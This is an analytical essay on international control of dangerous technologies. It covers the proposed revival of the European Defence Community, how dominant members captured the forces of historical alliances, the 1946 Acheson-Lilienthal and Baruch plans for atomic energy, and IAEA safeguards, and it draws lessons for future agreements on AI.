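In *European Defense Integration after Trump's Re-Election*, the lawyer Federico Fabbrini (2024) proposed a way around those twenty-seven votes. Four of the six signatories ratified the Defence Community treaty and never formally withdrew. Fabbrini argues that the treaty would enter into force if the other two, France and Italy, ratified it now. ALCIDE (2025), a group of scholars and policymakers, took up the idea, and members of both houses of the Italian parliament have introduced ratification bills.

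The plan depends on whether the four old ratifications still count. Schütze argues that they don't, because the 1954 agreements replaced the European army. Under the Vienna Convention, the main treaty on treaty law, a later agreement on the same subject can end an earlier one. Fabbrini and Franz Mayer answer in Verfassungsblog's *Why the European Defence Community Can Be Revived* (2026) that when European states mean to abandon a treaty, they do so explicitly, as their leaders did in 2007 with the failed European constitution. They and Niels Kirst add in Verfassungsblog's *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (2026) that the Western European Union left military matters to NATO, so it could not have been a substitute for the European army.

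Schütze's argument seems to me the stronger one. The Western European Union may have done little, but together with West Germany's entry into NATO it settled the questions the European army was meant to settle, and all six governments then behaved as if the older treaty was dead. One of his supporting points is weak, however. He says the treaty would have expired in 2004 because it was made for fifty years, but under Article 128 the fifty years start on the day the treaty takes effect.

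The two sides also disagree about EU law. Schütze argues that the EU's defence rules assume that each member has its own army, while the 1952 treaty forbids national armies. Fabbrini and colleagues reply that the rules leave defence to the members, who may merge their forces, and point to the EU treaty's reference to multinational forces. But the multinational forces that exist today, such as the Eurocorps headquarters in Strasbourg, draw on national armies and don't replace them.

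Even if Fabbrini's legal argument succeeded completely, it would not force an unwilling state into a common army. Fabbrini's group accepts that Germany or a Benelux state could withdraw, but says it would have to take an active step to do so. Schütze thinks German constitutional law would require Germany to withdraw, because the Constitutional Court treats control of the armed forces as part of German statehood. So under the plan, four parliaments would not need to vote again, but their governments would still have to decide whether to stay.

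Supporters of reviving the European Defence Community say the realistic alternative is separate national rearmament, with a German army that they expect to be larger than the French and British armies combined by 2030. They describe the revived Community as having a two-chamber legislature, but the treaty mentions two chambers only in Article 38, as part of a later organisation. The Community would therefore start with the same weak assembly that the treaty set out in 1952.

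The treaty would also place the army under NATO's American commander in wartime, which it is still hard to persuade the French to accept. Fabbrini, Kirst and Mayer suggest appointing a French general to the post. NATO's treaty allows this, but as Fix and Fiott explain, the American commander connects NATO's nuclear planning to the American chain of command. Replacing that officer could weaken the nuclear guarantee that many Europeans want NATO to preserve.

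France also has nuclear weapons now, which it did not have in 1954. Article 107 of the old treaty forbids making atomic weapons without a licence from the Commissariat, although the Council could remove them from the list of restricted weapons by a two-thirds majority. Article 9 is the harder obstacle because it lets few forces stay under national control. Keeping all of France's nuclear forces out of the European army would probably require an amendment, which all six states would have to ratify.

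## When does a shared force become the tool of its strongest member?

Some French deputies opposed the European army in 1954 because they feared that the German contingent would outweigh the French one. Members of other leagues have worried about their strongest member, often with good reason. A dominant member has captured a shared force when it can use that force for its own ends, even against other members, and they cannot stop it.

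### How Athens came to own the fleet

Greek cities drove back a Persian invasion in 480 and 479 BC. The islands and coastal cities of the Aegean wanted to keep fighting but hated the Spartan commander, Pausanias, so they asked Athens to lead them. Historians call their alliance the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where it kept its treasury and held its congresses. The Athenian general Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation) that the allies were at first independent and acted on the decisions of a common congress. Athens decided which of them would supply ships and which would pay money.

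Most of the allies came to prefer paying, because their men could then stay at home. Athens used the money to enlarge its own navy. Thucydides points out that allies who later revolted had neither the resources nor the experience for a war.

Suppose Athens has 100 ships and ten allies have 10 each, so the allies together can match it. Eight of them then decide to pay instead of supplying ships, and Athens builds 80 more ships with their money. The League still has 200 ships to send against Persia, but Athens now owns 180 of them.

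Naxos left the League in about 470 BC, and Athens besieged the island until it rejoined. A few years later Thasos revolted over a dispute with Athens about markets and a mine. According to Thucydides, it surrendered in the third year of a siege, pulled down its walls, and gave up its ships and the mine. The allies had joined the League to fight Persia, but Athens was now using the fleet they paid for to win a commercial dispute with one of them.

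In 428 BC Mytilene, a city on Lesbos, was revolting against Athens and sent envoys to Sparta. In the speech that Thucydides gives them, the envoys say that Athens' allies could not organise a common defence in time because too many of them had votes. They add that Athens had left a few strong allies nominally free. The presence of these allies made Athens' campaigns look just, and Athens could lead them against the weaker allies first.

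The envoys wanted Spartan help, so they had reason to make Athens look bad, and Thucydides did not record speeches word for word. But the war against Samos about twelve years earlier supports their account. Thucydides writes that the reinforcements that helped Athens starve Samos into surrender included thirty ships from Chios and Lesbos. By 431 BC, those two islands were the only allies that still supplied ships instead of money.

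After another failed revolt, the people of Chalcis had to swear that they would never rebel against "the people of Athens" and would denounce anyone who did. The oath did not mention the League.

Athens's rival, Sparta, controlled its allies with less effort. According to Thucydides, it collected no tribute but made sure that friendly oligarchies governed the cities in its league. Allies can therefore keep their ships and still lose their independence if the strongest member chooses who rules them.

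The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Coalition* (2025) offers the Greek alliance against Persia as one model for an agreement to halt superintelligence, and argues that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. But the Delian League, which grew out of that alliance, lasted until Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC, more than forty years after the main fighting with Persia had ended.

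### Prussia and the German Confederation

The German Confederation was a union of thirty-nine states, including Austria and Prussia, that lasted from 1815 to 1866. Unlike the Delian League, it had a lawful procedure for coercing a member, called federal execution. If a government failed to meet its federal duties, the Federal Assembly, where the states' envoys met, could appoint a commissioner and send in other members' troops. They could occupy the state, take over its government and abolish the parts of its constitution that violated federal law.

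The procedure worked against weak members. The Assembly used it against Brunswick in 1830 and in 1863 in Holstein and Lauenburg, two German duchies under the Danish king. Saxon and Hanoverian troops occupied the duchies almost without a fight. Prussia and Austria then wanted to invade Schleswig, which lay outside the Confederation. The Assembly refused to approve the invasion, but they went ahead anyway. After Denmark's defeat, Prussia pressed the Saxons and Hanoverians to leave Holstein as well.

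In June 1866 Prussia and Austria fell out over the duchies, and Prussian troops marched into the part that Austria administered. Austria asked the Assembly to mobilise the other members' forces against Prussia, and the Assembly agreed by nine votes to six. This was the nearest the Confederation came to enforcing its rules on one of its two great powers, although it was formally a mobilisation rather than a federal execution, which would have taken too long.

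The German Confederation's army consisted mostly of troops that its members had pledged to supply. Of its ten corps, Austria owed three, Prussia three, Bavaria one and the smaller states the other three. The Assembly could therefore call on seven corps against Prussia's three, but Prussia had pledged only part of its army, and several northern states also took its side.

Prussia declared the Confederation dissolved on the day of the vote and defeated the main Austrian army less than three weeks later. It then annexed Hanover, Electoral Hesse, Nassau and Frankfurt. The remaining northern states joined a new confederation, in which the king of Prussia commanded the army. Prussia could destroy the old league and set up another on its own terms, so it had not needed to take control of the old league's force.

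Madison said in 1787 that the penalties of an earlier German league trapped only the weak, and the events of 1866 fit that description well. But in 1850 Prussia had nearly fought Austria over whether federal troops could enter Electoral Hesse, and had backed down when Russia supported the Austrians. A league can sometimes restrain a strong member if another member is about as strong and has outside help. In this case, though, Austria and Russia restrained Prussia, and the Confederation's procedures had little to do with it.

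### The Warsaw Pact

The Soviet Union and seven East European states founded the Warsaw Pact in 1955. In the treaty, they promised to respect one another's sovereignty and not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. A draft *Statute of the Unified Command* (1955) required the supreme commander to carry out the resolutions of the Political Consultative Committee, on which every member had a seat.

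The Polish General Staff's *Memorandum on the Warsaw Treaty and the Development of the Armed Forces* (1957) complained that nobody had made clear how the Pact's commander answered to the political committee. It also contrasted Poland's position with that of the United States, Britain and France, which had interests around the world and so put only some of their troops under NATO's command, keeping the rest for use elsewhere. Poland would need its whole army for a war in Europe, and the "part" that the Pact wanted was close to all of it.

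The Polish staff proposed that each country's troops should fight only with approval from that country's constitutional authorities, and that the chair of a new military committee should change every year. The Warsaw Pact's top two commanders were still Soviet officers in 1983, as they had always been.

The formal command mattered less than this suggests, at least at first. The CIA's *Wartime Statues* says that the command existed largely on paper until the 1960s. It also describes a 1950 Polish exercise, five years before the Pact, in which a Polish army fought under a Soviet headquarters. Soviet control rested less on the command than on the troops stationed in several of the countries and on ruling parties that depended on Moscow, much as Sparta's had rested on friendly oligarchs.

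On 1 November 1956 Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that his country was leaving the Pact, and Soviet forces crushed his government within days. Soviet leaders had decided on the invasion the day before his announcement, so their main reason was probably the collapse of communist rule in Hungary, though the reference article *Warsaw Pact* says that the withdrawal prompted the invasion.

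Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 to end the reforms of its communist leader, Alexander Dubček. The Warsaw Pact's Political Consultative Committee never decided on the invasion, though it is often called a Warsaw Pact operation. Kramer, in *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*, describes how control moved from the Pact to the Soviet High Command, which meant rewriting the combat plans at the last minute. Moscow evidently did not trust the Pact's command to run what became the alliance's best-known operation. The allied troops helped mainly by making a Soviet decision look like a joint one.

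Kovalev (1968) justified the Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia afterwards in *The International Obligations of Socialist Countries*, an article in the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda*. He argued that a communist party could choose its own path only if it did not damage socialism at home or elsewhere. The Warsaw Treaty promised help against an armed attack, but on Kovalev's reading members also had a duty to police one another's domestic politics. In practice, Moscow would decide when that duty applied.

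Romania refused to take part, and its leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, publicly condemned the invasion. Romania expected to be invaded next and began to mobilise (Pascaru, 2025), but no attack came. Soviet troops had left Romania in 1958, the country did not border any NATO member, and Ceaușescu never threatened one-party rule. Albania, which did not border any loyal member of the Pact, formally left a few weeks after the invasion and also went unpunished.

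Romania stayed in the Pact and, as a paper from the Wilson Center explains, resisted Soviet claims to command by taking the treaty's language about equality literally. This worked well enough that Moscow had to find ways around it. In the late 1970s Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Pact's Soviet commander, wanted a statute that would put the allies' forces directly under the Soviet High Command in a war. The CIA's *The Soviet Union's Control of the Warsaw Pact Forces* (1983) describes how he got it:

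1. The allied defence ministers did not discuss the draft with one another, only with Kulikov.
2. Kulikov told the Polish minister, Wojciech Jaruzelski, that the others no longer insisted on having representatives at the high command, so Jaruzelski dropped the demand too. The Polish staff later learned that the others cared about it at least as much as they did.
3. Before the ministers met in Warsaw, Soviet officers threw out Jaruzelski's speaking notes and spent two days writing new ones.
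4. The statute then went to each government separately. The Political Consultative Committee, where Romania could have blocked it, did not vote on the final text.

By April 1980, every Warsaw Pact member except Romania had ratified the statute, under which the Soviet High Command would take command well before any fighting began. When the Pact rehearsed this in 1979, the Soviets never told their allies when the High Command had been activated, and they refused to explain the process when the Polish staff asked.

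American intelligence officers were describing an enemy, and they knew far more about Poland than about the other allies, probably because the Polish staff officer Ryszard Kukliński had spied for them until 1981. Their assessment also shows that the allies could bargain over money. Kulikov asked Poland to triple its spending on the Pact's forces, but the Poles negotiated this down to a rise of about 34 per cent, which the CIA doubted they would pay.

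### Nigeria and West Africa

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) began in 1975 as a trade bloc. More than half the people in its twelve current member states live in Nigeria.

In 1990, when rebels under Charles Taylor had nearly taken Liberia's capital, President Samuel Doe asked ECOWAS for help. A committee of five member states approved a force. Burkina Faso, which backed Taylor, denied that five states could act for the whole organisation. The UN Security Council had not authorised the operation either. Nigeria supplied most of the troops and money, as we would expect if enforcement depends on a single large state. The first commander was Ghanaian, but after a rebel faction seized Doe at the force's headquarters in September and killed him, Nigerian generals commanded the force from then on.

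The force went in to secure a ceasefire and ended up fighting Taylor alongside rival militias. But Nigeria paid heavily for leading the force and didn't get the result it wanted, since Taylor was elected president in 1997.

ECOWAS, then chaired by Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, threatened to use force in Niger in 2023 after soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum. It gave the soldiers a week to restore him. Nigeria's Senate advised against a war, and the military governments of Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. ECOWAS activated its standby force but never sent it. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso left ECOWAS in January 2025, after a year's notice, and nobody tried to stop them by force.

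On 7 December 2025 soldiers announced on television that they had removed Benin's president, Patrice Talon. Talon's government still controlled most of the army and asked Nigeria for help. Nigerian jets struck the plotters within hours, and ECOWAS announced a force with troops from Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Sierra Leone.

The table adds the Gambia, where a president refused to leave office after losing an election.

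| Crisis | Who wanted ECOWAS to act | Nigeria's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 1990 | A president losing a civil war | Led the force | Years of fighting |
| The Gambia, 2017 | The election's winner, sworn in abroad | Took part, but Senegal led | Old president went into exile |
| Niger, 2023 | Supporters of the deposed president | President in favour, Senate against | No force used |
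| Benin, 2025 | A government still in office | Sent jets and troops | Coup failed |

Nigeria took part every time ECOWAS used force, so its power largely explains what ECOWAS can do. It doesn't explain when ECOWAS acts, because Tinubu had much the same army for Niger in 2023 as for Benin in 2025. Regional agreement doesn't explain it either, since the region was split over Liberia. The clearest difference between Niger and Benin is that Benin still had a working government that could invite foreign troops. That also made Benin a much easier fight, so we can't tell from these two cases whether Nigeria was waiting for an invitation or for a war it could win quickly.

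Nigeria also has its own reasons to oppose coups. A few months after the authorities broke up a military plot against President Tinubu, Nigeria's defence minister warned that any coup there would fail (Hessoun, *Face à la contagion des coups d'État ouest-africains*, 2026). People also suspect Nigeria and ECOWAS together. When another coup failed in Niger in 2026, Nigeria had to deny any part in it. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria Denies Backing Failed Niger Coup* (2026), there were rumours that ECOWAS had supported the plotters, and people took this to mean that Nigeria had too.

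ECOWAS plans to deploy a counter-terrorism brigade by mid-2027, but it still depends on Nigeria for basics such as storage and transport. allAfrica's *Ecowas to Deploy Regional Stabilisation Force in 2027* (2026) describes Chinese-donated equipment that sat for years in a Nigerian barracks because the ECOWAS depot in Sierra Leone was not ready. An ECOWAS commissioner thanked Nigeria for "eventually agreeing to transport" it. In November 2026 ECOWAS inspected the infantry, aircraft, signals unit and naval vessel that Nigeria has pledged to the standby force, and found weaknesses in maintenance, communications and medical support, most of which only Nigeria can fix.

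allAfrica's *Ecowas, AU, Regional Blocs Sign Pact On African Standby Force Deployment* (2026) outlines a new agreement between the African Union and the regional blocs on who commands standby forces at each stage of an operation. Clearer rules on command might have prevented some of the quarrels over Liberia, but ECOWAS would still have had no alternative to Nigerian troops.

### Why nobody punished France

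When President de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's command in 1966, he gave foreign troops until April 1967 to leave France. The United States had tens of thousands of troops there, along with depots and air bases that its plans for a war in Europe relied on. President Lyndon Johnson was angry but told American officials not to criticize de Gaulle in public, and the troops left on time. French and NATO commanders then worked out how their forces would fight together.

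Johnson had little to gain from punishing France. De Gaulle had kept France in the treaty, and its territory still lay behind West Germany, which any Soviet attack would have to reach first. France also had its own army and had recently acquired nuclear weapons. And if the United States had tried to hold its bases there by force, it would have looked to the allies it was promising to protect like the Soviet Union in Hungary.

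France's withdrawal from NATO's military command shows that a very powerful member can accept a large military loss when using force to prevent it would mean losing its other allies. But France stayed in the alliance, so the case doesn't show what the United States would have done if an exposed ally such as West Germany had tried to leave altogether.

### Four conditions compared

How easily a strong member can capture a shared force depends partly on who owns the forces, whether members can leave, whether the other members can judge the strongest one, and whether the mandate can grow.

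| | Who owns the forces | Can members leave? | Can the others judge the strongest? | Has the mandate grown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delian League | Athens, more and more | No, Athens besieged them | No | From fighting Persia to subduing allies |
| German Confederation | Members, above all Austria and Prussia | Not lawfully | Yes, but Prussia won the war that followed | Prussia and Austria went beyond it in 1864 |
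| Warsaw Pact | Members, with Soviet troops based in several | Albania could, Hungary could not | No | From outside attack to domestic politics |
| ECOWAS | Members, above all Nigeria | Yes | Its court can, but cannot make Nigeria obey | From trade to civil wars and coups |
| NATO | Members, above all the United States | Yes, on a year's notice | No | From defence to Kosovo and Afghanistan |

Five leagues are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, and they are not a representative sample. Three are included because they are famous for domination or collapse, while historians write much less about leagues in which a strong member behaved well and nothing dramatic happened. The smaller members' accounts are also often missing. An Athenian general wrote the main account of the Delian League, and the small cities that paid for its fleet left very few records.

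The other members could not judge the strongest and make it obey in any of these cases, so this condition can't explain why NATO's members have fared better than the Warsaw Pact's. It might still matter a great deal if a league ever met it.

Who owns the forces is a better guide to what a strong member could do than to what it will do. The United States supplies most of NATO's power and has not subdued an ally, though it threatened Denmark over Greenland. NATO's mandate also grew, but every ally could block a new operation or decline to take part, as Germany declined to take part in Libya. Czechoslovakia could neither block nor opt out of the new duty that Kovalev described.

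Members' ability to leave seems to best distinguish the shared forces that became a tool of their strongest member from those that did not, but it depends partly on the other conditions. The Delian allies lost it when they stopped building ships, and Romania's freedom to act independently depended on having its own army and no Soviet troops on its soil. The ability to leave is also the hardest protection to build into an agreement on a dangerous technology. West Africa's other governments could let three members leave, but states that have agreed to stop a dangerous weapon or AI system might see a member's departure as the threat they had joined to prevent.

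## What happened when atomic energy was to be controlled by an international authority?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international authority control every plant that could make material for them. Governments argued over the proposal for more than three years and never set up the authority. The Americans behind the proposal also disagreed about whether the authority needed force to back it.

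### Bombers for the League of Nations

Aircraft were the first dangerous technology that reformers wanted to put under an international body with the power to punish. Stanley Baldwin, a senior British minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through" and that the only defence was therefore to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. According to *World police for world peace* (2009), Baldwin spoke favourably, though not very hopefully, of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. Civil aviation mattered because a government could turn its airliners into bombers.

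The historian Waqar Zaidi follows such plans from 1920 to 1950 in *Technological Internationalism and World Order*. Under the most radical ones, states would hand over their airlines and air forces to the League of Nations, which would use them to keep the peace. By the mid-1930s, as the fascist threat grew, some internationalists were willing to bomb in the League's defence. Zaidi argues that the British plans grew out of national enthusiasm for aviation as well as fear of bombing. Other governments might therefore reasonably have wondered how international the force would be.

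At the Geneva disarmament conference in February 1933, Britain proposed abolishing military aviation, with controls on civil aviation to make that possible. The American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the press report *Regulation of Aviation*. Germany walked out that October, and the conference never reached an agreement.

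### An authority that would sound the alarm

Zaidi describes how internationalists turned from aircraft to atomic energy after August 1945. The US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, then the department's second-highest official, and the committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency in Tennessee, chaired the consultants. Another member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

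In March 1946, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They rejected the obvious solution of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would often have to judge what a government intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good scientists would want such a job. They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind, and could not look for a factory that used a process they had never heard of.

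The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants that made bomb material. It would also do its own research, including on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could run safer reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority.

International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. Uranium was also the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so the Authority would have known what it had to control. The consultants thought a secret programme from mine to bomb would be too big to hide.

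A government could still seize one of the Authority's plants. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend a plant against its host country, and thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. They planned to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could take over the ones on theirs. The other governments would also have time to respond, because the offender would still have to build a bomb.

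*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes an example that one member of the group used to explain the idea. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and take the plant. Ruritania's scientists then need about a year to make a bomb. When the other members get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, they go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant first.

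The plan protected countries against surprise, but only if somebody used the year of warning. It also meant building plants that could make bomb material in countries that had no such plants, because a country without one would have nothing to take over. The consultants thought the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel to make it unusable in bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that this is not technically possible.

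### What Baruch added

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and his team complained that it offered only a warning device. As Wu recounts, Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable. Their groups unanimously opposed adding penalties, apparently because they thought penalties could not work under the political conditions of the time. Baruch went to Truman anyway and got his approval for them.

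In a speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the idea of an Authority and called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of anyone who broke the agreement. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
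- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or against its terms

Baruch suggested that the United Nations could also punish individuals on the principles the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

Baruch argued for removing the veto mainly because there would be no time for long debates. He estimated that a government that seized a plant could have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. But a year is long enough to hold a vote, and in 1950 the Security Council took only two days to recommend military help for South Korea. A veto prevents a decision however much time is left, so the principle that an offender should not judge its own case was a better argument for removing it.

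### Who would have done the punishing?

Baruch's speech did not say who would carry out the punishment. A later American memorandum gave the decision to the Security Council, which had no forces of its own.

The memorandum also suggested that the atomic treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack", which triggers the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, to include some of the steps that lead up to an atomic attack. If the treaty had counted seizing a plant as such a step, other states could have gone to war over it before any bomb existed and without a Council vote, so the dispute over the veto would have mattered much less.

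Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, argued that the veto hardly mattered because, if any country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by declaring war. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the veto would make little difference once the control system had broken down. They were largely right, since a majority vote might have helped a coalition find allies and bases but could not have supplied an army.

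The United States was also asking for enforcement without a veto, which it had rejected a year earlier. Its officials had insisted on a veto in 1945 partly because they would not let others order American forces into action. Wu quotes a 1948 Senate committee report that found each great power still unwilling to let its troops fight without its consent. Under Baruch's plan a violator could not have vetoed its own punishment, but any government could presumably still have refused to take part.

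In the early years, only the United States could have carried out an atomic attack as punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the Baruch Plan's penalties included the possibility of such an attack, although Baruch's speech does not mention one. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice.

Some people in the West wanted to use force to stop the Soviet programme, though even a monopoly on the bomb did not give the United States a reliable way to do so. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the American military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum threatening to use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners had great difficulty choosing targets. They also expected the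 Soviet army to overrun much of Europe in response. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the American public did not want another major war.

Punishing individuals would not have avoided this problem. The Allies could try Germany's leaders because they had already defeated and occupied Germany.

### The Soviet answer

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied to the American plan on 19 June 1946 by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months of its taking effect. At the same meeting, six governments, including those of Britain, China and Mexico, announced their support for the American plan, according to a telegram from the US embassy in Moscow (Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

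| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
| When American bombs go | Late in the process, on a date to be negotiated | Once control works | Within three months |
| Who watches for violations | The Authority's own staff | The Authority | A committee under the Security Council |
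| Who punishes | Left open | The Security Council, with no veto | States, under their own laws; the veto stays |
| Whose forces | At most a token UN guard | Not stated | Not stated |

Gromyko's penalties would have been nearly useless against a government that deliberately broke the treaty, because that government would have had to punish its own officials for following orders. His timetable also required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

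But the American timetable was just as one-sided. It began with a survey of the world's uranium, which would have revealed Soviet resources, and it set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking for both kinds of information before it decided whether to continue with the plan.

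Soviet leaders had other reasons to distrust the plan. Inspectors who located Soviet plants would also locate targets for American bombers, and the United States and its allies dominated the UN. In July, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, examines Stalin's cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any kind of verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested offering permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. But the bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union meant to keep its veto.

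The commission voted on its report, which included Baruch's proposals, at the end of December 1946. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the Soviet Union objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union did have a veto, and in March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the commission.

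In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed letting the control bodies decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", but the American side did not explore which cases those might be. The commission also failed to agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant. The Americans cared most about what happened to the nuclear material inside, while the Soviets would not discuss control of that material separately from destroying the weapons. By May 1948 the commission was reporting a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks were over by the end of that year.

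### Why did the talks fail?

The two governments disagreed about who should own the plants and when the United States should give up its bombs, and a compromise on the veto would have settled neither question. The veto is still the easiest explanation for the plan's failure, because Baruch and Gromyko argued about it so much. Wu cites the view of Bernhard Bechhoefer, who wrote a history of the arms control talks, that Baruch's stand on the veto let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". On this view, the dispute spared Moscow from having to defend its position on inspection.

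The American monopoly was a more serious obstacle. The United States had sent most of its wartime army home and was relying on the bomb to balance Soviet troops in Europe, so giving it up would have left the Americans much weaker there. If they kept it until the last stage, the Soviet Union would have to stop its own programme with only a promise that the Americans would give up the bomb later. Any timetable would have left one of them exposed for a while, and neither trusted the other enough to accept that.

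Inspection created a similar problem. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. Stalin opposed admitting foreign inspectors. The historian Joseph Lieberman suggested that Moscow might have compromised on inspectors if Washington had accepted Soviet control of Eastern Europe, but Wu rightly treats this as a guess that nobody can test.

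Both sides also acted in bad faith. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Truman had lost interest by the middle of 1946, around the time of Baruch's presentation, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that his administration continued the talks only for propaganda.

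Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin's decision to build a bomb and the timetable each seem to have been enough, but the veto does not. If the two governments had settled everything else, they could probably have agreed on wording for the veto, because each would still have decided for itself whether to fight. Stalin's decision is harder to separate from the American monopoly. He might have wanted a bomb anyway, but facing a rival that already had one gave him a very good reason to build his own. Historians know much less about how Stalin made his decisions than about how the Americans made theirs.

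### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these events for lessons about AI. The most encouraging lesson is that a radical plan for international control can become official government policy. But this happened just after a world war and the destruction of two cities had made the danger obvious. AI has caused no comparable disaster, so support for similar plans may be harder to win.

The warning that support for international control is fragile applies beyond atomic energy. Many powerful Americans backed international control while they thought they would have to give up little, and dropped it when the Soviet Union refused their terms. The same can happen whenever a government is ahead and thinks it can stay ahead.

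American leaders misjudged how long their country would be the only one with the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. It took four. Groves controlled much of the secret information, so he could dismiss his critics as ignorant. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe listed secrecy as a difference between atomic energy and AI, because AI research was much more open. The leading AI companies have since become more secretive about how they build their best systems, so a government could easily depend on a few insiders to estimate a rival's progress.

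The problem of who goes first would arise for AI too. A country with a lead would have to give it up, and the countries behind would have to open their facilities to inspection. Zaidi and Dafoe think a fair bargain would have been easier in 1946 if the two powers had been about equal in both atomic and conventional strength. An AI agreement might therefore be easier to reach while the leading countries have similar capabilities, since none would have a large advantage to give up.

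The strategic value of atomic bombs levels off once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off. If they are right, governments would have a stronger reason to keep developing AI, and a secret programme could bring larger gains.

The warning system is the part of the 1946 plan that transfers worst to AI. The consultants could rely on early warning because bombs needed uranium, large plants and about a year of work after a government seized the plants. Training an advanced AI system also takes large facilities and a lot of time, so other governments might notice a forbidden project before it finished. But a government that seized a data centre holding a finished system might be able to use the system the same day, and copy it elsewhere before anyone could bomb the building.

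Ownership of AI would be harder to transfer as well. The American government owned its bomb plants and could have offered them to an authority, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. A government would first have to take control of their systems or persuade the companies to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that AI, unlike atomic energy in 1946, is already in use across the economy, so an international authority that owned every dangerous AI facility might end up running part of many countries' ordinary business.

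## What can inspectors do when they have no force behind them?

In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead of the authority that the Americans had proposed in 1946. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants but owns none of them and commands no troops. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gave the agency most of its work by requiring states without nuclear weapons to accept its inspections, or "safeguards".

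If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the response should go roughly like this:

1. The state reports what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare its reports with what they find.
2. Inspectors report any non-compliance, through the agency's director general, to its thirty-five-member Board of Governors.
3. The board tells the state to put things right and reports it to the Security Council. It can also cut off the agency's technical help and suspend the state's rights as a member, but it has no heavier penalties.
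4. The Council decides on a response, and governments carry it out or act without one.

The accounting in the first step is fairly exact. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as about enough for one bomb. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent is three-fifths uranium-235, so about 42 kilograms of it contains that much. The agency aims to check such material every month, because a government might need only a few weeks to turn it into a weapon.

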